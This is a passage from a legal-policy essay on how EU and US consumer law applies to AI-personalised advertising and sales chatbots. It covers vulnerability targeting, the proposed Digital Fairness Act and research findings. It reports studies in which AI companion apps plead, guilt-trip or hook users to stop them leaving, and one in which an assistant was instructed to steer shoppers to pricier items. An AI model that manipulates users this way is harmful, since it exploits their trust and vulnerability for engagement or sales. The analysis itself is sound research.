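The best-known evidence of emotional targeting is weaker than its reputation suggests. In 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked document that Facebook's Australian office had prepared for a bank. It described how the company could tell when teenagers felt stressed or anxious or needed a confidence boost. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum present the episode as Facebook letting advertisers target unhappy teenagers. Facebook replied that nobody had used the analysis to target ads and that it offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state. The document is evidence that staff promoted the capability to an advertiser, but not that any ad used it.

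Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company had told advertisers when teenagers were feeling worthless. She gave the example of a girl who deletes a selfie and then sees an ad for a beauty product. Her account is first-hand and specific, but Meta rejected it as false.

The evidence on targeting people with money problems is firmer. In 2013 the staff of the US Senate's commerce committee published an investigation of data brokers, which are companies that collect and sell personal information. The brokers sold lists of consumers under names such as "Rural and Barely Making It" and "Credit Crunched: City Families", and the investigators noted that these would appeal to sellers of high-cost loans. In 2023 the news site The Markup found 650,000 audience categories on Xandr, an advertising marketplace owned by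 Microsoft, including one for people prone to depression. Brokers usually keep only the categories that someone wants, but a list of categories doesn't show who bought them or how the ads were worded.

Concern about ads in chatbots still goes well beyond the evidence. The ICO writes about what systems "may" infer, and the stressed chatbot user who gets a discount on wine is a hypothetical case. The law firm Freshfields similarly argues that the evidence behind the EU's reform, set out in the Commission's 2024 review of consumer law, is sometimes too weak for definite conclusions, particularly on personalisation. Freshfields advises companies affected by these rules, but its criticism is reasonable.

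Evidence would also be missing if the practice were hard to observe. A journalist can find a data broker's list called "Credit Crunched", but not an unnamed correlation between late-night messages and loan sales that exists only inside a model. Given the history of data brokers, somebody will probably use such correlations if they are profitable and legal.

### Digital vulnerability

The legal scholar Natali Helberger and several co-authors argue that everyone is vulnerable online, because the seller designs the environment, observes how each person behaves in it and adjusts it accordingly. They think EU law is wrong to assume that most consumers can look after themselves and that only a few groups can't. They set out their theory of digital vulnerability in a 2021 study for BEUC, the European consumer organisation, and in the article *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*.

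The argument has three steps. First, weakness comes and goes. A confident, well-paid lawyer is an average consumer on most days, but perhaps not in the week after her father's funeral. Second, everyone has dispositions that become weaknesses only in certain conditions, and a company that continuously tests messages on people can learn those conditions. Third, the system can help create those conditions. An app that keeps someone awake until two in the morning can then sell to him while he is tired.

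If this theory is right, a list of vulnerable groups will miss many of the people whom personalised advertising could hurt most. It will also include some who need no help, such as a shrewd woman of 80. The theory applies particularly well to generative advertising, because a model can write an advert for the lawyer during her bad week without assigning her to any group.

Helberger and her colleagues want the law to focus on the relationship between trader and consumer. They would require traders to justify how they use people's data, instead of requiring consumers to prove that a practice was unfair, as the law does now. In May 2026, the DSA Observatory, which researches EU platform regulation, published a brief with a similar proposal. It would add a duty of "digital professional diligence" to consumer law and state explicitly that exploiting the imbalance between traders and consumers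 online is unfair.

If everyone is vulnerable, as the theory holds, the word no longer identifies the people in most danger. The lawyer and the woman facing eviction are both exposed to an optimising system, but the woman might lose her home because of a bad purchase. The theory is a good argument for raising the general standard of protection, but it is less helpful to a judge deciding whether a particular ad took advantage of a particular person.

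### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

According to the European Commission's explanation of the proposal, the commissioner had a political mandate to address online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes". The proposal addresses this in three articles, each with a different scope.

Article 5(3) revises the test for vulnerable consumers. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the new list of causes of vulnerability keeps age and credulity, replaces infirmity with disability, and adds personal misfortunes and other circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The addition comes from the directive's rules on aggressive selling, where exploiting such a misfortune already counts against a trader who knows about it.

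Experts disagree about whether this is progress. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome it as recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks it sets the threshold too high. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, she argues that financial pressure, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how someone responds to a sales pitch.

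They are partly comparing the proposal with different texts. It is broader than the directive's text, which mentions no circumstances, but may be narrower than the 2021 guidance, which accepts vulnerability that depends on context without requiring it to be grave. A court could find that eviction impairs a person's judgment but that an ordinary bad night doesn't, and the bad night is the sort of weakness that personalised advertising is best placed to find.

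Article 12 would stop traders from using profiling to target ads at anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor, and from using special categories of data to profile people of any age for ad targeting. In substance, this extends two bans in the Digital Services Act from online platforms to other traders, so it would no longer matter whether a chatbot is a platform. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), by the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, had recommended the rule on minors, with the same threshold, so that online traders would face the same rule as platforms.

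Article 13 would bar a trader from using profiling to set someone's price in a way "reasonably likely to cause harm" if the trader knew, with the same degree of certainty, that the person was a minor or vulnerable. Article 12 would not give vulnerable adults similar protection from personalised ads. If a shop worked out that a man was newly bereaved, it could not use this to charge him a harmful price, but it could use it to decide what to advertise to him, as long as it used no sensitive data.

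According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities more generally, but Article 12 leaves it out. Parliament and the Council could add the ban and cite the impact assessment in support.

A breach of Article 12 or 13 would be unfair in itself, so authorities would not have to show that the practice distorted anyone's decision. For other ads aimed at vulnerable adults, they would have to rely on the general rules and a separate ban on manipulative interfaces.

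### A boundary that firms can apply

The technology industry's main objection to a wider ban is that companies would have to pry into people's lives to know which weaknesses to avoid exploiting. *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, reports on a discussion the association held in Brussels in September 2026 with officials, consumer groups, academics and companies. Many participants agreed that a test based on people's changing circumstances would make companies collect or infer more about them, possibly including their health or sexual orientation. This would conflict with data minimisation, the GDPR principle that a company should use no more personal data than it needs.

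IAB Europe argues that restricting ads that target "negative mental states" would amount to a de facto ban on personalised advertising. It says companies can't lawfully detect such states without explicit consent, so none could comply.

A rule against using unhappiness to choose or write ads doesn't require companies to find out who is unhappy, and a company that never looks for unhappiness can easily comply. A rule against ever showing certain ads to unhappy people would be different, because companies would have to identify those people to avoid showing them the ads. If companies can't lawfully detect negative mental states, a rule against using unhappiness would only take away something they already weren't allowed to do.

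The objection is stronger against software that finds weaknesses by accident. To check whether its sales system has started targeting people in debt, a company has to know, at least for a sample, who is in debt. It could do this without keeping a file on every user, either by studying volunteers who agree to share their finances or by running the system on invented conversations, some from people with money trouble and some from people without, and comparing the ads.

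The proposal largely reflects the industry's point. Under Articles 12 and 13, traders need not process extra personal data to work out whether someone is a minor or vulnerable. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog observes that this provision and the "reasonable certainty" threshold make the bans narrower than they first appear.

The threshold of reasonable certainty suits age better than debt, because advertising systems work with probabilities. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users in a city, and 500 of them are in serious debt. A model correctly flags 400 of the 500 and mistakenly flags 475 of the other 9,500. Of the 875 people flagged, 46% are in serious debt, compared with 5% of all users. A lender that advertises only to flagged people therefore reaches about nine times as many debtors per ad as one that advertises to everyone. Yet any one flagged person is slightly more likely not to be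 in serious debt, so the lender could honestly say it was not reasonably certain that she was vulnerable. A rule for this kind of targeting would have to depend on what the system was selecting for, rather than on what the trader knew about each person.

CIPL (2026), a privacy think tank with corporate members, argues that the GDPR already gives extra protection to children and to particularly sensitive data. This is a fair argument against repeating those protections in another law, but they do not help an adult whose weakness is a lack of money.

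Another way to avoid intrusive profiling is to regulate the product. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit requires loan ads to warn that borrowing costs money, and lets member states ban ads that stress how easily or quickly people can get a loan. A lender can follow both rules without knowing anything about the people who see its ads. But lawmakers have to foresee which products are dangerous, which is hard because someone having a bad week can overspend on almost anything.

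### The loan ad under each rule

In the first version of the loan ad example, the woman writes that she is two months behind on her rent and has reached her credit card limit. In the second, she never mentions debt, but the model infers it from her questions about how long an eviction takes, what to cook for a week on €20 and whether her wages will arrive before a public holiday.

| | She states the debt | The model infers it |
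|---|---|---|
| Consumer directive, Article 5(3) | Debt is not listed, but the 2021 guidance would count it | The same, with more dispute about what the lender could foresee |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Banned if the ad exploits her situation, distorts her decision and is likely to cause significant harm | The same, but exploitation is harder to prove |
| Digital Services Act | Allowed, unless she is a minor or the profiling uses sensitive data | The same |
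| Proposal, Article 5(3) | She probably counts as vulnerable | She may, if her situation is as grave as the model thinks |
| Proposal, Article 12 | Allowed, unless she is a minor or the profiling uses sensitive data | The same |
| Proposal, Article 13 | Applies only if profiling also affects her price | The same, and the lender may not be reasonably certain |

The AI Act offers the best chance of stopping the ad in either version. Over-indebtedness counts as an economic situation under the Commission's guidelines, and an expensive loan could well cause her significant harm. The authority would still have to show that the system exploited her situation. In the first version, it could cite her messages and the ad's offer of "cash tonight" in response. In the second, the authority would need the system's records, or a test showing that similar conversations without signs of debt produce a different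 ad.

Even if a court treated her as vulnerable under consumer law, it would still have to find the ad misleading or aggressive. The ad is accurate, but it could still mislead people in her position, perhaps by emphasising the speed of payment so much that they overlook the cost. The rules on aggressive selling require the trader to know about her misfortune, and the lender may never have seen the conversation. But the directive's definition of a trader includes anyone acting on a trader's behalf, so an authority could argue that information held by the chatbot company's system also counts as the trader's knowledge.

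The rules on profiling could protect her better in the second version, where the system infers her debt from questions about eviction and cheap meals, because that is plainly profiling. In the first version she writes about her debt herself, so the company can say that it only matched an ad to the topic, as a newspaper might print a bank's ad beside an article on mortgages. The comparison is weak when the system also writes the ad around her situation, but it could keep a simple match outside any rule that depends on profiling.

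If she mentions only her debt, neither Article 12 nor the Digital Services Act forbids the ad for the expensive loan. If she also explains that she fell behind because depression kept her off work, and the system uses this to profile her, the ad relies on health data. Article 12 would then forbid it, as would the Digital Services Act if the chatbot is an online platform. Both rules would apply whatever the loan cost, so they would also forbid an ad for a cheap credit union loan if it relied on the same data.

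## Pressure, emotional appeals and obstructive design

Sellers can pressure people by asking repeatedly, making it awkward to leave or making a refusal feel unkind, all without lying to them or targeting a particular weakness. EU lawmakers wrote the older rules against such pressure for doorstep and telephone salespeople, and the newer ones mostly for websites. An AI assistant that pleads with customers fits neither set of rules neatly, because it behaves like a salesperson but is part of a website.

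### What makes a sales practice aggressive

Under Articles 8 and 9 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is aggressive if a trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence that is likely to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice and lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

The directive leaves harassment and coercion undefined. It defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, even without force or threats, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. A garage has such power over a customer while her car is in pieces. A mechanic who hints that the repair would go faster if she also bought a maintenance plan is probably using undue influence.

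Courts look at the timing, place and persistence of the pressure, any threatening or abusive language, and any obstacles to cancelling a contract. They also consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a serious misfortune, such as the borrower's in the loan ad.

The blacklist in the 2005 EU directive bans eight aggressive practices. One is making customers think they can't leave the premises without signing a contract. Another is guilt-tripping consumers by telling them explicitly that the trader's job or livelihood is in danger if they don't buy.

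The EU's Court of Justice considered pressure in a 2019 case about Orange Polska, a phone company whose couriers brought customers contracts to sign on the spot. The Court held that this practice was not aggressive in itself. It could become aggressive if, for example, the courier warned that the terms would be worse later or said that his employer might give him a bad evaluation if the customer didn't sign.

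### Whether a trusted assistant has power over its user

Someone who has used the same AI assistant for two years may have told it about her health, her marriage and her salary. The company that runs it can use this knowledge to decide when to make a sales pitch and how to word it. The European Commission accepted in its 2021 guidance on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive that using information about people's vulnerabilities for commercial purposes can amount to undue influence.

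A user may also rely on the assistant's judgement. If she asks it to compare insurance policies, the assistant determines which ones she sees. English contract law similarly presumes that a solicitor has influence over a client because the client depends on the solicitor's advice. EU courts don't have to follow that comparison, but it shows that trust can create power without any threat.

On the other side, a garage has the customer's car, but the assistant has nothing its user needs back, and she can close the window and ask a rival. Trust alone cannot amount to a position of power, because then every popular brand and every good butcher would hold one.

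Undue influence also requires pressure. A reader might completely trust an assistant like those in the book-choice experiments and feel no pressure from its slanted descriptions. In that case, if any rules covered the assistant's behaviour, they would be the rules on misleading practices.

A court could reasonably find a position of power when a consumer confides in an assistant every day, but hardly when she started using a shop's chatbot five minutes ago. The DSA Observatory wants an explicit rule against exploiting the imbalance between traders and consumers, and this would resolve much of the disagreement.

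### The American test for unfairness

US federal law has no separate category of aggressive practices. The FTC can instead use the word "unfair" in Section 5, which Congress defined in 1994 along lines that the agency had laid down in 1980. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
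- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

A small harm can be substantial if it affects many people. If a false deadline costs a million shoppers a little money each, the combined harm could therefore count, though perhaps not under the EU AI Act. Emotional distress does not usually qualify as substantial harm. If a shopper buys a candle because an assistant made her feel guilty, the injury is the money she spent, not the guilt.

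The second condition is harder to meet. The FTC's 1980 statement gives the example of a seller who takes a household appliance apart for "inspection" and won't reassemble it until the owner signs a service contract. A shopper can escape a chatbot's plea much more easily. The third condition would do little to help the shop, because pleading offers shoppers no obvious benefit.

### Rules for buttons and screens

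Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Its examples are giving one choice more prominence than another, asking users again for a choice they have already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join.

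Article 25 does little to regulate selling. It excludes practices covered by the consumer directive or the GDPR, and it applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, which publish material from their users. A shop that sells its own candles is therefore not covered. ChatGPT came under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules in September 2026, according to ZDFheute's *Digital Fairness Act gegen Online-Tricks* (2026). But those rules also cover very large search engines, to which Article 25 does not apply, so it may not apply to ChatGPT either.

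Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend similar wording to every trader with an online interface. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this would close a gap that the Digital Services Act deliberately left open.

The proposal also adds ten designs to the blacklist. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, they include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Next Web also mentions false low-stock claims, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks existing law often already forbids such designs, but that regulators have had to prove unfairness through complicated assessments, which has done little to stop the designs.

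The European Commission could add practices to the ten by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers the legislature gives it. This would help with AI sales tactics, which may change faster than the EU can pass laws. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power and would extend it to the whole blacklist, including offline practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over whether outright bans are too essential a part of the law to delegate.

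### Whether a sentence counts as design

Some of the ten designs, such as pre-ticked add-ons, only make sense on a screen, but others work just as well in conversation. An assistant can falsely claim that only two mattresses are left, or keep trying to change a customer's mind.

The argument for excluding sentences from Article 10 starts from the ordinary meaning of the words. In its consultation before the proposal, the European Commission described dark patterns as practices "deployed through the design of digital interfaces", according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked*. If every sentence on a website were part of its design, Article 10 would govern all online advertising copy, and the separate rules on misleading and aggressive practices would be needed much less. When text is generated, there may also be no designer who chose the sentence.

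The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps, and forbids manipulation in how a company operates it as well as in how it looks. Regulators already treat some wording as a dark pattern, such as "confirm-shaming", in which a shop labels its opt-out button with something like "No, I like paying full price". The button works, so any manipulation comes from the words. A chatbot's interface is mostly words, and people often leave by saying goodbye.

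Article 17 of the proposal, on addictive design, treats certain AI interactions as features, alongside autoplay and endless scrolling. Companies would mostly have to let people switch such features off, and Domínguez de Olazábal worries that they will use this option as a defence for manipulation. Article 29 would ban any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. An authority could use it against a shop that removed a forbidden pop-up but had its chatbot deliver the same message.

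An AI assistant's behaviour can sensibly be treated as a design feature if it is repeatable, but not if it is one strange sentence in one conversation. If a shop's assistant pleads with customers to stay whenever they try to leave, the plea is a feature in the same way as a pop-up, whoever or whatever wrote it. An authority could check whether the behaviour is repeatable by starting hundreds of conversations, saying goodbye in each and counting the pleas.

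### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Researchers have already done this with AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend, partner or confidant. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps 200 times each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read and classified every reply.

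In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, followed by implying that the chatbot would suffer if the user left. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies, which lowers the average across all six apps to 31%.

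The 1,200 goodbyes that the abstract calls "real" were sent to real apps, but not by real users. To see whether real people say goodbye to chatbots, the researchers searched three other sets of conversations and found farewells in 12% to 23% of the conversations. The share could exceed half among the longest conversations, so the tactic would mostly reach an app's most engaged users.

In the main experiment, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. After sending a goodbye, they received one of six replies and could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others.

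| Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Would quit the app | Would speak badly of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |
| A demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
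| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the plain goodbye. The paper's headline claim is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but engagement after the plain goodbye was close to zero. The most effective reply, the hint, kept people for about 80 seconds more. The comparison also favours the tactics, because a plain goodbye ends a conversation while the other replies invite an answer. A neutral question might have kept people talking too.

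The hint worked by making people curious, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Anger also made people write more, often to object. Guilt explained none of the effect. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this, since guilt usually depends on a closer relationship than people form with a chatbot in fifteen minutes. Among people who kept writing after the plea that Jessie needed them, just over half replied politely, including one who wrote, "You have been more than enough".

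The researchers did not measure trust directly. The closest evidence is that people shown the plea were much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, and more inclined to think its maker deserved to be sued. The hint had no significant effect on any of these, although people rated it as more manipulative than the plain goodbye. One participant in the earlier experiment posted a screenshot on Reddit, where others called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive".

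### What the study implies for selling

Nobody in these experiments bought anything. Staying in a chat for another minute is little trouble for a paid participant, and someone who politely answers a pleading chatbot may still refuse to buy from it. We therefore can't infer from the study how many candles the pleading assistant would sell, or how a plea would affect a lonely person who has talked to the same companion for months, for whom guilt might matter much more.

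It is more informative about companies that earn money from attention. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads at the time, so longer conversations could bring in more advertising revenue without a sales pitch. The Digital Fairness Act would confirm that continuing to use a service is a commercial decision, an interpretation that Sibony and colleagues say already exists. Under that interpretation, a tactic that only keeps people chatting could be an unfair commercial practice.

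The results also suggest that the market will restrain some tactics more than others. A shop that wants repeat customers has more reason to remove a plea that makes them want to leave for good than to remove the hint, which kept people in the chat longest and annoyed them least. Software that maximises time in the chat would tend to start using the hint even if nobody asked for it. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the companies designed the replies they found or the models learned them in training.

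### The pleading assistant and three variations

The blacklist entry covers only claims that a salesperson's job or livelihood is at risk. The assistant that says it will be hurt if a shopper leaves without buying makes a similar appeal, but about its feelings. An assistant that said the shop would shut it down for missing its sales target would come closer to the entry.

Under the general test for aggressive practices, an authority would have to show that the plea significantly impairs the average shopper's freedom of choice. A one-sentence plea probably doesn't, since she can close the window, and a similar plea in the companion experiment added less than half a minute. The case would be stronger if the shop knew that the shopper was lonely and had come to depend on the assistant.

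A simpler objection is that the shop has no basis for claiming that its software will be hurt. In the EU, that claim could be a misleading statement about whoever is speaking for the trader. In the United States, the FTC would likewise have a stronger case for deception than for unfairness. If the assistant pleads with customers every time they try to leave, Article 10 of the proposal would probably apply too, provided that courts accept conversation as part of an interface.

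**A true countdown.** Suppose the assistant instead says that a sale ends at midnight, and it does. None of these rules forbids this. The shopper may feel rushed, but she needs the information to decide, and the urgency matches the facts.

The case is harder if the system creates a deadline just for her. As she moves to leave, it offers her 10% off for ten minutes, and then the price goes back up. The statement is true, though the shop invented the deadline only to hurry her. The blacklist doesn't cover this, because its entry on time limits requires a false claim. An authority would have to argue that the offer was aggressive or, under the proposal, manipulative. However, if she would get the same discount again tomorrow, the deadline is false.

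A false countdown is the easiest case, because an authority only needs to show that the deadline was false and doesn't have to measure how much pressure it put on people. The existing blacklist bans falsely stating that an offer will be available only for a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision. A false deadline also meets the FTC's test for deception. The European Commission's 2024 review of consumer law treated false urgency as a way of putting unnecessary pressure on people, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025).

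Suppose the shopper says no twice and the assistant makes the same plea a third time. Persistence is a factor in judging whether a practice is aggressive, and the blacklist bans persistent and unwanted solicitations by phone, email or other remote media. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that this ban could cover ads in an email inbox if they appeared often and regularly enough and the user had not consented. Asking about candles did not amount to agreeing to hear the same plea three times, although the shop could reply that the shopper opened the chat herself.

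The proposed ban on repeated attempts to reverse a decision fits this case better. It would need to allow some bargaining, because an assistant that offers a lower price after a refusal gives the shopper a new reason to buy, unlike one that only rewords its plea. A language model can make the same request three times without repeating a phrase, so an authority would have to count requests regardless of wording.

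## How strongly the ads work, and how much effect the law requires

An advertisement can be unfair under the general clause of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Article 5(2), even if it is neither misleading nor aggressive. An authority that relies on this clause has to show that the trader fell short of a professional standard and that the practice is likely to change what people decide, so it needs some idea of how strongly the ads work.

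### The general clause

Under the general clause, a practice is unfair if it meets both of these conditions:

- It breaches professional diligence, which is the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader who follows honest market practice and acts in good faith.
- It materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to.

A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques, the clause does not require significant harm, so overpaying for a mattress by €15 can be enough.

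The clause matters most for the labelled sales assistant, which can favour the sponsored mattress without misleading or pressuring anyone. An authority could still argue that a diligent trader doesn't offer to help a shopper compare mattresses and then slant the comparison.

Nobody has settled what diligence requires of a company that lets software write its ads. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) recommends making "fairness by design and by default" part of the duty of diligence. CERRE would use fairness by design only to interpret the existing duty, and DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology industry trade association, objects that a blanket duty of fairness by design would be too vague. The existing standard may already require some checking of what the software writes. A shop that gave a new salesman a target and never listened to his conversations with customers would not be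 taking much care, and the same seems true of a shop that never checks what its sales software has learned to write.

### Compass Banca and cognitive biases

Critics have long complained that real people are easier to mislead than the "average consumer" the law uses as its standard. In November 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how far the law should take this into account, in a case about an Italian bank.

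Between 2015 and 2018, Compass Banca offered insurance to customers taking out personal loans. Some of the cover had nothing to do with the loan, and customers could refuse it. Italy's competition authority concluded that many people nevertheless thought the loan and insurance came as a single package. It wanted the bank to leave seven days between signing the two contracts. The bank offered other commitments, but the authority thought them insufficient and in 2019 fined the bank €4.7 million for an aggressive practice. On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer was still a perfectly rational buyer, or someone with the limited attention and predictable errors that behavioural economists describe.

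The Court kept the old definition but held that it leaves room for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. Someone can be reasonably observant and well-informed without noticing everything or knowing the details of a particular deal, so a trader can't blame customers for not knowing what it should have told them. But the risk of a bias alone does not make a practice unfair. It must be "duly established" that, in the specific situation, the practice materially distorts a reasonably careful person's behaviour.

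The Court held that offering a loan and insurance together was not aggressive in itself, because it puts no pressure on anyone. It could still be misleading, which was for the Italian courts to decide. According to *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on the ruling, the circumstances the Court mentioned included the complexity of the contracts, the short time for accepting the offer and the fact that people who apply for loans are normally in need. That last point could help the woman in the loan ad, because if need is normal among loan applicants, a court can take hers into account without first deciding that she belongs to a vulnerable group.

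Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, see the ruling as a cautious step that leaves a rather high threshold for unfairness based on biases. They note that the Court did not respond to the Italian judges' remark about the growing risk of cognitive influence in modern markets. They expect national courts to differ on when a distortion is established.

The Court also repeated that the average consumer test is not statistical. Judges decide for themselves how a typical person would react. An authority can therefore win without running an experiment, and a company's records of a million customers would not settle a case.

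### When every shopper sees a different ad

The general clause refers to the average consumer whom a practice reaches or, if the trader directs it at a particular group, the average member of that group. This standard is easy to apply to a television commercial but much harder to apply when a shop's system writes 10,000 different mattress ads for 10,000 people.

A court that asks how an average adult would react to one of the ads could miss its effect on the person who saw it. A system that looks for the words most likely to work on one reader will often produce an ad that has little effect on other people. For example, an ad that exploits one man's fear of back surgery may look quite harmless to a judge who has no back trouble.

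A court could instead consider the average member of a group of similar people, such as men who worry about back pain. But the system may never have sorted anyone into groups, and the more features the court includes, the smaller the group becomes, until only the man himself is left. In its guidance, the European Commission accepts a group of one for highly personalised practices, but courts don't have to.

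An authority could instead treat the whole system as the practice. The directive's definition of a commercial practice includes a trader's "course of conduct", so the authority could examine how the system affects all 10,000 people. This suits generated ads better, because the shop chooses the system's goal and limits but may never read the individual ads. But if the system serves 9,500 people well and pushes the other 500 into bad purchases, its effect on the average consumer looks fine.

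BEUC wants the EU to redefine the average consumer to reflect that anyone can be vulnerable online. DIGITALEUROPE thinks a redefinition would upset settled principles of EU law. CERRE sees no need for a fundamental revision and suggests putting the Court's recent case law into the recitals of the new Act. CERRE's solution would be the least disruptive, but a judge could not work out from a recital restating Compass Banca which of the 10,000 ads to look at.

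### Better writing and closer fit

An AI-written personalised ad can outsell an ordinary one because it is better written or because it suits the reader. Suppose 2.00% of people buy after seeing an ordinary ad, 2.15% after an AI-written ad that is the same for everyone, and 2.20% after an AI-written ad tailored to each of them. The total gain then splits into two parts:

(2.20 − 2.00) = (2.15 − 2.00) + (2.20 − 2.15)

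In this invented case, better writing adds 0.15 percentage points and the closer fit adds 0.05. The rules on profiling and sensitive data restrict only the fit, so if most of the gain comes from the writing, a company can obey all of those rules and keep most of its advantage.

An experiment needs all three kinds of ad to measure the two parts separately, but many include only two of the kinds. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that show how easy it is to confuse the parts.

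In the first study, 400 Americans each saw an ad for an imaginary phone. The picture was always the same, but the one-line message was written for people high in either openness (a liking for new ideas and experiences) or neuroticism (a tendency to worry). Human writers wrote two of the four messages and GPT-3.5 wrote the other two. Open people who saw the model's message for open people rated their intention to buy at 4.14 on a five-point scale, against 3.69 for other people who saw it. The neuroticism message did not show this benefit. Anxious people rated their intention to buy at 3.77 and others at 4.15, though that difference could be due to chance. Among people whose personality matched the message, the model's ads did about as well as the human ones. When participants picked a favourite from all four messages, the model's two received 51.1% of the choices.

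The model matched human writers, but the study doesn't establish how much the personalisation added. The researchers compared how different people responded to the same ad, and open people may be more interested in new phones anyway. The researchers write that open participants preferred the tailored messages to "generic ones", but no participant saw a generic message.

In the second study, 800 people compared a human-made ad for the phone with an AI-made one. This time the models had no information about the reader. Each pair of ads used a general principle of persuasion, and 59.1% of people preferred the AI version and 40.9% the human one.

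| Principle | Preferred the AI ad |
|---|---|
| Authority, such as expert endorsement | 63.0% |
| Consensus, or the product's popularity | 62.5% |
| Cognition, or rational arguments about features | 59.5% |
| Scarcity, such as a limited-time offer | 51.5% |

This is decent evidence that AI systems can make more appealing ads without any personal data. The pictures contributed too, since many participants praised the colours or the way image and text went together. The evidence about sales is weaker, because nobody bought a phone and each group compared only one pair of ads. Scarcity gave the AI version no significant advantage, and participants' comments suggest that people distrust urgent offers whoever makes them.

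The two studies differ too much to show that general persuasion beats personalisation. The second used much newer models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4), AI-generated pictures and a different measure of success.

Meguellati and colleagues also overstate their finding that people prefer AI ads even when they recognise them. Participants who correctly identified the AI ad were almost evenly split, as 50.3% had preferred it and 49.7% had preferred the human ad. The researchers compare the 50.3% with the 40.9% of all participants who chose the human ad, rather than with the 49.7% in the same group.

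Earlier research on personalised messages is mixed, judging by Meguellati and colleagues' survey. In 2024 Sandra Matz and her co-authors reported four studies in which messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles did better than messages that weren't personalised. Political experiments have since suggested a smaller advantage. Lisa Argyle and colleagues, using the older model GPT-3, found that personalisation added only modestly to a well-crafted generic message. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4 was about as persuasive as political campaign professionals, but that matching the model's persona to its audience added little on average. In an experiment with live debates, GPT-4 beat human opponents about two-thirds of the time when it had demographic facts about them, but beating a human doesn't by itself show whether the facts or the model's general skill made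 the difference.

These political findings may understate how much personal data can help a seller. They mostly concern how an argument is worded, on subjects where people already have opinions. An advertiser can also use personal data to choose which product to show someone and when. The loan ad probably works mostly because it reaches a woman on the evening she is worrying about rent, and an experiment that varied only the ad's tone would not measure that effect.

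### Shopping with real money

Zac and Gal tested AI shopping advice on actual purchases. They gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, and others had help from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items within the budget.

People with an AI assistant spent more than those who searched for themselves. The instructed assistant had the largest effect, raising spending by more than €1 on average. It said "why not invest just a bit more" to a person looking for a plain black T-shirt. Amazon user ratings of the T-shirts did not differ meaningfully between the groups, although ratings are a rough measure of quality.

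Participants who used an assistant trusted it less than others trusted ordinary search and found the task harder, but they still spent more. The ordinary assistants also raised spending, although they had not been instructed to. The researchers attribute this partly to the products shown, because the assistants favoured established brands while Amazon's search tends to favour best-sellers. An authority that looked only for higher spending would therefore flag even assistants that no advertiser had paid to influence.

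### The fund-choice experiment

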